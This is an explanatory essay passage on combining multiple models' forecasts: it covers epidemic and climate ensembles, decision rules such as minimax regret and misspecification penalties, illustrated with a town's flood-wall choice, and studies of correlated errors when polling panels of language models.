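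A real-time test avoids it altogether. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, entered a revised system in the 2025–26 season, forecasting influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus. This version combined many machine-written models instead of picking one. It consistently matched or beat CDC's ensembles, and Bracher and Funk report that it ranked first for all three diseases. It took this real-time test to show that AI systems can now produce epidemic forecasts at least as good as those of the combined expert teams.

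Bracher and Funk advise anyone who has to test forecasts on past data to reconstruct the data as they stood on each forecast date. This matters in economics too, because statistical offices revise figures such as economic growth for years. Tests of AI forecasters can also leak later information, since a language model may have learned from text written after the forecast date.

### Treating one model as the truth

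Climate scientists can't yet compare forecasts of warming in 2100 with what happened, so they use the perfect model test instead, treating each model in turn as the real climate. The share of models whose future warming falls inside the forecast's intervals is a coverage rate, as it is for epidemic forecasts.

The test is good at exposing a bad method. Weights that fit noise in the past will forecast the stand-in's future poorly, and if the combined intervals are too narrow for the spread among the models, too few of the stand-ins' outcomes will fall inside them. Before running the test, the analyst should remove models closely related to the stand-in from the ensemble. A model that shares most of the stand-in's code will predict it well, which would make the method look too accurate, because no model in the ensemble is that closely related to the real climate.

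A little algebra shows why the test misses an error that all the models share. Suppose model *i* projects *c* + *b* + *e*ᵢ, where *c* is the value the projections should centre on, *b* is the shared error and *e*ᵢ is the model's own deviation. When model *j* stands in for the climate, the error of a plain average of the others is

(*c* + *b* + average of the other *e*) − (*c* + *b* + *e*ⱼ) = average of the other *e* − *e*ⱼ.

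The shared error *b* cancels, so the test result is the same whether *b* is zero or five degrees. The real climate does not contain *b*, so if it equals *c* plus a deviation of its own, the forecast's error is *b* plus the kind of error that the test measured. If *b* is twice the standard deviation of the error measured in the test, 95% intervals that contained 95% of the stand-ins would contain the real outcome only about 48% of the time.

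For example, a forecast that the temperature contrast across the tropical Pacific would shrink could have passed this test easily, although the real contrast grew.

Only observations can reveal an error that all the models share. Old projections of global temperature have matched later observations well, and reconstructions of the last ice age provide a check under very different conditions. Neither comparison fully tests a forecast for 2100, but failing either one shows that a model gets the real climate wrong.

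### How far a good record reaches

Passing a test justifies relying on a forecast only for the same quantity, equally far ahead, and in similar conditions. The hub's record for deaths did not justify trusting its case forecasts, nor did its record at one week justify trusting its forecasts at four. Reich and colleagues warn that forecasts for three and four weeks ahead can look accurate for months before a long run of failures. They would want to see good forecasts through both the rise and the fall of another wave before extending the forecast range again.

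Detecting rare failures takes a long record. If a forecast has a 5% chance of a disastrous miss each week, and the weeks are independent, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 60 weeks without one. A hospital whose forecast has had no disastrous misses in just over a year therefore cannot rule out a risk of that size.

Testing is even harder for the town with the flood wall. The plain average of its models' flood chances is 5%, and the wall is worth building above 6%. The town would need nearly 500 years of records from a river that had not changed to distinguish a true flood chance of 5% from one of 7% with reasonable confidence. With 40 years of records, the observed frequency could easily be off by three percentage points. The town can test parts of its models, such as their predictions of how quickly the river rises after heavy rain, but it will have to decide about the wall before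 it can know whether the 5% is right.

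## Choosing an action when models disagree

The town has to decide about the wall while its three models still give different yearly chances of a flood: 1%, 2% and 12%. The table shows the average yearly loss from each choice if a particular model is right.

| | 1% model | 2% model | 12% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Wall | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Whether the town should build the wall depends on its decision rule. If it weights the models equally and minimizes expected loss, it does not build, because the expected loss is 5 without the wall and 6 with it.

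Under the *worst-case rule*, the town finds each action's largest loss under any model and chooses the action for which that loss is smallest. The rule uses no weights. The largest loss is 12 without the wall and 6 with it, so the town builds the wall.

*Minimax regret* chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an action does than the best one under the same model. If the 1% model is right, the best choice is no wall, so building one has a regret of 6 − 1 = 5. Under the three models, building has regrets of 5, 4 and 0, and not building has regrets of 0, 0 and 6. The largest regret is 5 with the wall and 6 without it, so the town builds. If the highest estimate were 10% instead of 12%, the largest regret without the wall would be 4 and the town would not build, though it still would under the worst-case rule.

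In a choice like this one, minimax regret amounts to comparing the 6% threshold with the midpoint between the lowest and highest estimates, which is 6.5%. The 2% model doesn't affect the result, and neither would ten copies of it. A town that uses minimax regret or the worst-case rule can therefore skip the difficult work of counting independent models. But the most extreme models then determine its decision, even if they are badly built.

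If the town averaged the regrets instead of looking at the largest, it would make the same choice as it would by comparing expected losses. The average regret is 2 without the wall and 3 with it, and the expected losses, 5 and 6, also differ by 1.

### Doubting the whole list

The worst-case rule and minimax regret protect the town from trusting the wrong model on its list. They do not help if every model on the list is wrong. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, by Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci, proposes a rule that treats these as separate worries. It works as follows:

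1. The decision-maker lists the models that they can defend on scientific grounds.
2. They also consider every other probability distribution, but give each one a penalty that grows with its distance from the nearest model on the list.
3. For each action, they find the distribution that makes the expected loss minus the penalty as large as possible.
4. They choose the action for which this number is smallest.

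The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, multiplied by a constant *k*. Nobody then has to search through the unlisted distributions, because the answer for a listed model *q* is

adjusted loss = *k* log E_*q*[exp(loss/*k*)],

where E_*q* is the average under model *q*. The score of an action is its largest adjusted loss under any listed model. A small *k* makes it cheap to move away from the models, so it stands for strong doubt about the whole list. As *k* grows, the rule turns into the ordinary worst-case rule.

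With *k* = 50, the 2% model gives an adjusted loss without the wall of

50 × log(0.98 + 0.02 × e²) = 6.01.

The distribution behind this number has a 13.1% chance of a flood. Its expected loss is 13.1, and subtracting a penalty of 7.1 for being so far from 2% leaves about 6. If the wall never fails, it costs 6 under every distribution, so building is just barely the better choice for a town that had only the 2% model and doubted it this much.

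| Adjusted loss without the wall | 1% model | 2% model | 12% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt about the list | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| *k* = 100 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 18.7 |
| *k* = 50 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 28.5 |
| *k* = 25 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 50.1 |

The decision depends heavily on *k*. At *k* = 25, the town would build even if all three models put the chance of a flood at 1%. One way to judge *k* is to ask whether the town could use its records to rule out the distribution that determines the decision. If the chance of a flood were 13.1%, a 40-year record would contain two floods or fewer about 9% of the time. The town has two floods on record, so it can't rule out that distribution, but it has some reason to think the distribution is too pessimistic.

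Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that if a decision-maker allows for too many ways in which a model could be wrong, there may be little of value left to say about the decision. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, describe the same difficulty for methods that take the worst case over a set of distributions around a central estimate. If the model is wrong, a narrow set may leave out the true distribution and make the decision too optimistic, while a set wide enough to include it also includes many unlikely, pessimistic distributions. They propose starting from an estimate that a few odd observations cannot move far. In one test, where 20% of the data were outliers, the usual estimate was closer to a wrong distribution than to the true one, while theirs was closer to the true one.

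The rule uses only the worst listed model because of an assumption called *caution*. A cautious decision-maker takes a certain outcome over an uncertain one unless the uncertain one is at least as good under every model. Someone who finds this too strict can drop the assumption and take a weighted average of the adjusted losses across the models. With equal weights, the town then builds for any *k* below about 250. Doubt at that level is mild, raising the three chances only from 1%, 2% and 12% to about 1.5%, 3% and 17%, so the original decision not to build holds only if the town trusts its models almost completely.

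*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* also gives these weights a clearer meaning than they have in Bayesian model averaging. If all the models are wrong, a weight can still be the probability that a model is the closest on the list to the truth, but not the probability that the model is true.

### An improbable model and US inflation

Minimising expected loss can also produce very cautious choices if one of the models predicts a disaster. Cogley and Sargent (2004), in *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation*, used this to explain why inflation stayed high until the early 1980s. By the mid-1970s, the data already favoured a theory in which the Federal Reserve could bring inflation down without causing lasting unemployment.

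They imagined a central bank with three models of the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and unemployment:

- In the Samuelson–Solow model, higher inflation can keep unemployment lower permanently.
- In the Solow–Tobin model, it lowers unemployment only for a time.
- In the Lucas–Sargent model, only unexpected inflation affects unemployment. Planned inflation has no benefit, so the best target is zero.

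Every quarter from 1960 to 2002, the imaginary bank re-estimated the models on real data and updated their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then chose the policy with the lowest expected loss from inflation and unemployment, averaged over the models.

The Samuelson–Solow model started with 98% of the probability and kept nearly all of it through the 1960s. In the early 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, contrary to the model, and within five years its probability was close to zero. The Lucas–Sargent model's probability reached about 50% by 1973 and almost 100% by 1975. But the bank did not choose zero inflation. At the end of 1975, its best policy was to lower inflation only from 7.75% to 6.25% over two years.

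The other two models kept the bank from cutting inflation faster. As estimated at the time, they implied that holding inflation at zero could make unemployment swing further and further from its normal level. If the resulting losses grow faster than the bank discounts the future, their total is infinite, and even a tiny probability of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite. For most of the time before 1985, at least one of the two models implied such a loss. The bank therefore set policy to avoid disaster under whichever model predicted it, much as it would have under the worst-case rule. Raising the Solow–Tobin model's starting probability from 1% to as much as 60% hardly changed the policy during the high inflation of the 1970s.

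A finite loss can also block a policy. A model with a probability of 1% can do so if the loss it predicts is more than 99 times the gain under the other models.

A bank in this position should check where the prediction of disaster comes from. In 1975, the Samuelson–Solow model implied that lowering inflation by one percentage point for two years would mean losing about 58% of a year's output. When Cogley and Sargent estimated the same relation with inflation explaining unemployment, instead of the reverse, the loss fell to roughly zero. Models estimated this way fitted the data about as well, so the predicted disaster depended largely on a technical choice that had little to do with the economic theory.

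The explanation is less convincing as history. It shows how a careful bank could have behaved, but leading economists of the late 1970s did not think the models that predicted large losses from lowering inflation were improbable. Arthur Okun, for example, estimated that lowering inflation by one percentage point would cost about $200 billion, roughly 10% of a year's output. Policymakers who believed such figures already had a reason not to lower inflation, even without the risk of an unlikely disaster. The hypothetical bank would also often have chosen higher inflation in the 1970s than the United States actually had.

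The case still shows a weakness of averaging over a long list of models. Cogley and Sargent warn that a central bank that kept adding unusual models could become paralysed, because every policy might be disastrous under one of them. One remedy is to drop any model whose probability falls below a threshold. After 1977, only the Samuelson–Solow model predicted an infinite loss from zero inflation, so dropping it would have removed that obstacle to choosing zero inflation.

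### Policies tuned to one model

A central bank can also look for a policy that works reasonably well under all its models, even if it isn't the best under any of them. Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, looked for such a policy for setting interest rates, using three models of the US economy. In one, today's inflation and spending depend on what people expect to happen. In another, inflation and output depend only on the past. The third combines the two.

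The best policies for the forward-looking model were "super-inertial", meaning that they put a weight greater than one on last quarter's interest rate when setting this quarter's. The economy stays stable in this model because people expect the later increases and cut their spending at once, so the increases need not go on. In the backward-looking model nobody reacts to expected increases, and the same policy makes the economy unstable.

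Some of these policies were designed in earlier work to be robust to wrong parameter values or unusual shocks in a single model. The designers kept that model's account of how people form expectations, so they left out most of the structural uncertainty.

Levin and Williams then searched for a simple rule with three settings: how strongly the interest rate responds to its own last value, to inflation and to the gap between actual and potential output. They first minimised the average loss across the three models, then the largest. Rules with a moderate response to the last interest rate did well in all three models, as long as the bank cared about both inflation and output. If it cared only about inflation, no simple rule worked in all three.

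A compromise was possible because the models differ in how much results worsen when a bank departs from the best policy for each model. In the forward-looking model, a bank does only slightly worse with a moderate rule than with the best one. In the backward-looking model, a departure can make results much worse. The compromise should therefore stay close to the best policy for the model in which departures do the most harm, even if that model is no more likely than the others.

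Whether a policy counts as robust also depends on the models used to test it. In *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, Levin, Wieland and Williams had earlier found that a type of simple rule did well in four models, while more complicated rules tuned to one model typically did badly in the others. But people looked ahead in all four models, and the same simple rules typically make the economy unstable in the backward-looking model.

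### How fast to cut emissions

The choice of rule can shift climate policy by decades. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* built 100 climate-economy models by combining five damage functions, five scenarios for population, growth and emissions, two climate models and two versions of the cost of cutting emissions. It found the best policy for each model, then tested all 100 policies under every model.

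Minimax regret selected a policy that reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. About 80% of the candidate policies take longer, and 30% take until after 2100. Maximising expected welfare, with every model given the same probability, selected a policy that reaches net zero nearly thirty years later than the minimax-regret policy. Under the minimax-regret policy, peak warming averaged 2.2°C across the models and never exceeded 2.6°C. Across all combinations of policies and models, peak warming averaged 2.6°C and reached 5°C.

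The date is early because emitting too much carbon leads to larger regrets than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tons too much led to an average regret about four times as large as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as large. Cutting emissions too fast wastes a limited amount of money, but cutting too slowly can be far worse if warming slows economic growth year after year, because the losses build up. One of the five damage functions, from a 2015 study by Burke and colleagues, includes this effect on growth and accounts for the highest regrets, especially when combined with a high-emissions scenario.

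The flood wall decision has a milder version of the same asymmetry. The town can waste at most 6 a year by building the wall, but without it the expected annual loss rises with the chance of a flood and is not capped at 6.

The rule probably doesn't explain all of the thirty-year difference. The researchers also ranked the 100 policies by average regret, and again the winner reached zero emissions in 2050. But as the flood example showed, minimising average regret with equal weights selects the same policy as maximising average welfare, provided that regret is measured in units of welfare and both rules choose from the same policies. Here, the regret rules had to choose from the 100 candidates, while the equal-probability policy could follow any path. Some of the difference may therefore come from how the researchers set up the comparison. A fairer test would add the equal-probability policy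 to the candidates and compute its regrets.

The result also depends heavily on the most severe damage function. If later research discredited it, as happened to the damage function in the NGFS scenarios, the minimax-regret policy could change greatly. Equal averaging would change less, because only a fifth of the models use that function. The study also leaves out climate tipping points, which could make slow action look worse. It includes few alternatives for the cost of cutting emissions, and adding more could make fast action look worse. Its policies are fixed at the start, whereas a real government could speed up or slow down as it learned more.

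### When the models agree on what to do

Some decisions don't require a combined forecast. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* points out that people managing an outbreak need to know what to do, and seldom need to know which model is correct. It cites work by Li and colleagues on Ebola, in which the models' projections varied widely but their estimates of the relative effectiveness of control measures were often very similar. Studies of foot-and-mouth disease found that the best measure could become clear fairly early in an outbreak, while the models still disagreed greatly about how large the outbreak would be. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, which compared reopening strategies for a US county, the models differed on how many people would fall ill but largely agreed on how the strategies ranked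 for public health.

Models with different projections can still rank the options in the same order if the disagreement affects all the options in the same way. Suppose three models project 2,000, 10,000 and 80,000 cases if nobody acts. If safer burials prevent 40% of the cases in every model and extra clinics prevent 25%, burials prevent more cases whichever model is right. If both cost the same and a health agency can afford only one, it can choose burials without weighting the models.

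But if the agency must decide whether safer burials are worth the money, it needs to know whether they will prevent 800 cases or 32,000. The town faces the same kind of decision about the flood wall. All three of its models predict that the wall would prevent floods, and they differ only on how often floods would occur without it.

Agreement on a ranking, like agreement on a forecast, can come from a shared mistake. If every model assumes that people will accept safer burials, their agreement is no evidence about what happens if families refuse.

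When the rankings conflict, an agency can merge the projections and rank the options by the result, or rank the options under each model separately and count each ranking as a vote. Voting doesn't account for how much is at stake. In the flood example, not building the wall ranks first under two models and building it ranks first under the third, so the wall loses by two votes to one. It would still lose if the third model put the chance of a flood at 90%.

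### Wider sets for higher stakes

A decision-maker who always considers the worst case over every plausible distribution will be very cautious even about small matters. The *confidence approach*, developed by Brian Hill, avoids this by letting the set of distributions depend on the stakes. Roussos, partly in joint work with Richard Bradley and Roman Frigg, adapted it to ensembles of models and applied it to hurricane insurance. It has four steps:

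1. Arrange the plausible distributions in nested sets. The wider the set, the more confident the decision-maker can be that it contains the truth.
2. Judge how much is at stake in the decision.
3. Take the smallest set that gives enough confidence for those stakes.
4. Apply a rule such as the worst case to that set only.

Suppose the town thinks the chance of a flood is probably between 1% and 2%, and is nearly certain that it is between 1% and 12%. A farmer with a shed by the river would lose 0.1 in a flood and could protect the shed for 0.006 a year. The stakes are low, so the farmer uses the narrow set, 1% to 2%. The worst expected loss is then 2% of 0.1, or 0.002, which is less than protection costs, so the farmer doesn't protect the shed. The stakes are high for the wall, so the town uses the wide set and builds it.

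Minimising expected loss would give the same answer in both cases, because protection costs 6% of the possible damage each time. Supporters of the confidence approach see its different answers as an advantage, since a farmer can recover from losing a shed more easily than a town can recover from a flood. But the approach can give odd results when small decisions add up. A thousand farmers with such sheds would each decide against protection, while a council deciding for all of them would protect every shed, because it would face the same stakes as the town, a loss of 100 against a cost of 6.

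The approach also requires someone to order the sets of models from narrow to wide. If the experts agree on a best estimate, they can widen the sets around it step by step. If they disagree, they have to report how confident they are in each range, as the IPCC did for sea level, so that an official can tell which models belong in the narrow set.

### Objections from Bayesians

Many Bayesians reject all of these departures from expected loss. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if they had a single probability distribution and maximised expected value. One axiom, the *sure-thing principle*, is that if two actions have the same result whenever some event happens, that result should not affect the choice between them.

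*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* recounts Daniel Ellsberg's best-known challenge to this axiom, which uses an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think black has a chance below one-third. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black has a chance above one-third. No single distribution fits both choices. People make these choices because they prefer bets with known chances, and they often stand by them.

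Bayesians can call this a mistake. Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler reply that when people have neither past frequencies nor any real symmetry to guide them, any single distribution they adopt will be partly arbitrary, and admitting this may be more rational than picking one for the sake of consistency. Their argument applies better to the collapse of an ice sheet than to next week's hospital admissions, for which there are years of scored forecasts.

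A more practical objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice between the others. Suppose a developer offers the town 4 a year to build on the floodplain, which would double flood damage to 200. The losses under the three models would be −2 (a gain), 0 and 20.

| Largest regret | Without the offer | With the offer |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 6 | 6 |
| Wall | 5 | 8 |
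| Accept the offer | – | 14 |

The town turns down the offer, which has the largest regret, but it now also decides against the wall. The offer would have been very profitable if the 1% model were right, so it increases the wall's regret under that model. Defenders of minimax regret can reply that regret is about missed opportunities, and the offer is a new one. But the offer contains no information about the river, and a developer who wanted to stop the wall could make such an offer on purpose. The worst-case rule and expected loss do not have this problem. A town that prefers minimax regret should at least settle the list of serious options before it calculates any regrets.

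Robust rules can also lead people to abandon their own plans. Take the two autumn models from the section on merging. One gave a 90% chance of a wet autumn and a 10% chance of a flood if the autumn was wet, and the other gave the reverse. Suppose a flood costs 100, and after a wet autumn the town can rent pumps for 30 to prevent it. In summer, a plan to rent the pumps if the autumn is wet has an expected cost of 27 under the first model and 3 under the second. Doing without pumps has an expected cost of 9 under both. The worst-case expected cost is therefore 27 with the pumps and 9 without, so the town plans to do without them.

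Then the autumn turns out wet. The chance of a flood is now 10% or 90%, depending on the model, and the worst case without pumps is a loss of 90. The town rents the pumps after all, although its plan had already allowed for a wet autumn. A Bayesian who began with equal weights would have stuck to the plan, because the updated weights still put the chance of a flood at 18%, and an expected loss of 18 is less than the cost of the pumps.

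The town could avoid the reversal by committing itself to the summer plan. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* treats its main example as a commitment of this kind and sets the problem aside. Alternatively, the town could drop models that have predicted badly, or weight the models and update the weights. Bayesians aren't fully protected either, because if something happens that none of their models allowed for, they have to change their list of models, and their old plans may no longer make sense.

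The last objection is that the results depend on which models someone chose to include, and that a set of distributions does not update with new data by itself. Averages also depend on the choice of models, as the near-copies of climate models showed, but one extreme model usually moves an average less than it moves a worst case. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, address the updating problem by deriving the set from Bayesian probabilities for the models, with a wider set for a more cautious decision-maker. As data accumulate and the probabilities concentrate on one model, the set shrinks and the decision approaches the one the decision-maker would make if they knew that model was right. If every model is wrong, though, the set can shrink around a wrong answer, so they add a separate allowance for misspecification, based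 on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The town would need this allowance even with a long flood record, because more river data would not by themselves add a missing dam to its models.

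## Polling language models as a panel of experts

An agency that wants another opinion on a flood or an epidemic can now ask a large language model, a program such as Claude, GPT or Gemini that learns from vast amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. Many users ask several models and combine the replies, averaging numbers and probabilities and taking a majority vote on choices. Developers also use panels of models to grade other models' work when human graders would be too slow or too expensive.

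Polling several models is meant to cancel out their individual errors. Nine independent judges who are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions produce a correct majority 90% of the time. But models from different companies may not be independent. Their developers train them on much the same public text, fine-tune them in similar ways and build them on the same basic architecture. A mistake that is common on the web could therefore lead all of them to the same wrong answer.

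### Three forecasters that count as little more than one

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The outcomes were already known, so each model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors of the three pairs of models had an average correlation of 0.77. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. By the formula for the effective number of models, three models with this correlation count as about 1.2. (Spiro gives 1.3.)

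Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is rough because those figures come from earlier research on other questions. Chance variation in the outcomes also raises the correlation, as it does for epidemic forecasts. Still, much of the error was avoidable. The Metaculus crowd had a *Brier score* (the average squared error of the probabilities) of 0.084, while the best model scored 0.161, though the crowd could follow the news and the models had only the question and some background. All three models also overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would leave a bias of 11 points.

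These models are now several generations old, but newer ones also make very similar forecasts. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, before each of the 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. The models' forecasts (not their errors) had an average correlation of 0.94. Averaging all seven forecasts improved on the typical model's Brier score by only 0.005, and the individual scores were between 0.51 and 0.55.

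That similarity may not be a fault. The best model did as well as the bookmakers, so there may have been little left to predict. The models also cited betting odds far more often when they could search the web, so some of their agreement may come from reading the same odds.

*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on 144 questions from prediction markets, after removing market prices from the material the models could read. The best model had a Brier score of 0.217, worse than the markets' 0.176. Averaging the four models' forecasts did no better than using the best model alone, so here the models agreed with each other but were less accurate than the markets.

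### Do human forecasters take over the errors?

If people rely on the same few models, their forecasts could become more alike. Spiro's second study tested for this using 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. It compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first one after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved slightly towards the answers that the three models later gave, but both tended towards the truth. After adjusting for this, the crowd had moved about 2% of the way towards the models' answers, which was statistically indistinguishable from no movement.

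This is weak evidence that people resist the models' influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and it covered only the first few months of ChatGPT. Metaculus forecasters are also more accurate than the models, so they have less reason to copy the models than an official with no expertise in the subject does.

Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT, the crowd had overestimated much the same topics as the models did (a correlation of 0.87). The models may have learned these errors from people, but with only five topics the correlation could easily be due to chance.

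### The same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. To measure shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers only questions that both models got wrong and counts how often they gave the same wrong answer. The data come from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | If they chose wrong answers at random |
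|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models, which a user would most like to combine, made more similar errors. On Helm, when two models of average accuracy were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure was about 74%. Having the same developer added only 2 percentage points. On HuggingFace, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, having the same developer added 7, and having the same base architecture added 8. Choosing models from different companies therefore removes only part of the similarity.

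Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the tests. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will tend to give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, so random choice is a low baseline for judging agreement.

### Why a vote can lose to one good model

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of the models got 84.3% right. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%, and three others also beat the vote. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

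A vote picks the most popular answer. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option, so the correct answer usually needed nearly half of the 15 votes to win. If the wrong votes had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, five correct votes could have been enough. On 27 of the questions, three or fewer models were right, so the vote had almost no chance. Those questions account for more than half of the vote's roughly 48 errors.

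Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answers but that voting cannot recover them. The 98.4% is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks. If 15 models guessed at random and independently, at least one would be right on

1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7%

of the questions. The vote was also much better than the average model, which got about 75% right. As with the epidemic ensembles, combining protected the user from a bad pick but did not match the best member.

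A user could try to do better than a vote by predicting which model to trust on each question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested four methods of doing this, called *routers*, on 15 models. The best single model got 92.3% of questions right, and a perfect router would have got 96.7%. The best real router achieved only 9% of that improvement, which could be due to chance. Another router was a language model given a description of each model's strengths, and it chose the same model every time. It is apparently hard to predict from a question's wording which model will get it right.

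Even a perfect router fails when every model is wrong, and correlations between pairs of models do not show how often that happens. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of question and three models:

| Kind of question | Wrong models in panel A | Wrong models in panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all three | none |
| 2 | first only | first and second |
| 3 | second only | first and third |
| 4 | third only | second and third |

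In both panels, each model is wrong half the time and the errors of any two models are uncorrelated. Yet all three models in panel A are wrong together on a quarter of the questions, while at least one model in panel B is always right. Chen found that all 67 models failed together on 5.2% of a set of 330 mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the share predicted by a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations. That estimate is based on only 17 problems.

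### Panels of judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors were so correlated that the nine counted as 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent, so a user who treated a unanimous verdict as almost certain would be badly overconfident. Agreement was still useful, since the majority was wrong 37% of the time when the judges disagreed.

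Kohli estimates that ten people judging the same kinds of sentence would count as four to six independent votes. This comparison is fairer than Spiro's because the questions are the same, but it somewhat favours people because the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Giving more weight to better judges hardly helped the models. Across four tests, the stable weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

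Like the COVID-19 ensemble, a panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used language models to check product descriptions. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt counted as only 2.6 votes, but the panel beat every individual judge.

### Thirty answers to one question

Numerical estimates give errors a better chance to cancel, because one model can be too high and another too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this with 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity. They asked 15 models each question about 350 times and measured errors in powers of ten. They split each error into three parts:

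error = the model's overall bias + its typical extra error on that question + the deviation of that one answer.

Averaging repeated answers reduces only the last part. The second part made up about 91% of the variance, so averaging answers from 30 copies of a model reduced error by a median of only 1.7% compared with a single answer. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%. Different models also made similar errors. All tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, though this tendency explained only about a sixth of the error that a model repeated across its answers to the same question.

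Debate made the answers look more reliable without making them much more accurate. After three rounds in which copies of a model saw one another's answers, their disagreement had fallen by 93%, but their shared error had barely changed. Anyone who used the remaining spread to measure uncertainty would be far too confident. The study used small models without extended reasoning, so the exact figures may not apply to the leading models.

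### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Users usually ask a panel because they do not know the answer, so they cannot calculate its error correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, propose a check that works without known answers:

1. Pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one is true.
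2. Ask two models about each claim separately.
3. Count the pairs for which both models accept both claims.

In every pair counted, both models have accepted the false claim, even if the user doesn't know which claim that is. There are therefore at least as many shared errors as counted pairs. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs out of 100, and in six of those they also both accept the true claim. The check finds those six but misses the other four, in which at least one model rejects the true claim.

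In tests on 15 models, the check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset. It fails when users need it most, because a model can be consistent and still wrong. If two consistent models share a false belief, both accept the false claim and reject the true one, so their answers are as consistent as they would be if the models were right.

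Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on the models' *activations*, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes a claim. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, the detector ranked the shared error as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of claim. On new datasets, this fell to about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Their work also explains why choosing models from different families may achieve little. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with error correlation *r*, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

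*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong in 9.8% of cases. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering the error rates to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the activations, shared errors rose slightly.

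### Where panels do help

Panels of different models can still improve forecasts. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best team of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. The best team combined two forecasts from a model specially trained for forecasting with one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out worsened the team's forecasts the most, because its forecasts differed more from the others'. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini made almost no difference. The researchers chose the best team from 101 possible teams using the same questions they scored it on, so its advantage would probably be smaller on new questions.

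Discussion may also work better among different models than among copies of one model. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), small groups of different models that agreed on an estimate were more accurate in four domains than a much larger pool of separate answers from the same models. The most accurate model changed from task to task, so users could not have picked the best one in advance.

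Even averaging repeated answers from one model can help if the answers vary enough. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search lowered the Brier score by 6.6%. This was more than the 1.7% reduction from repeated numerical estimates, probably because each search can turn up different pages.

### Different prompts or different information

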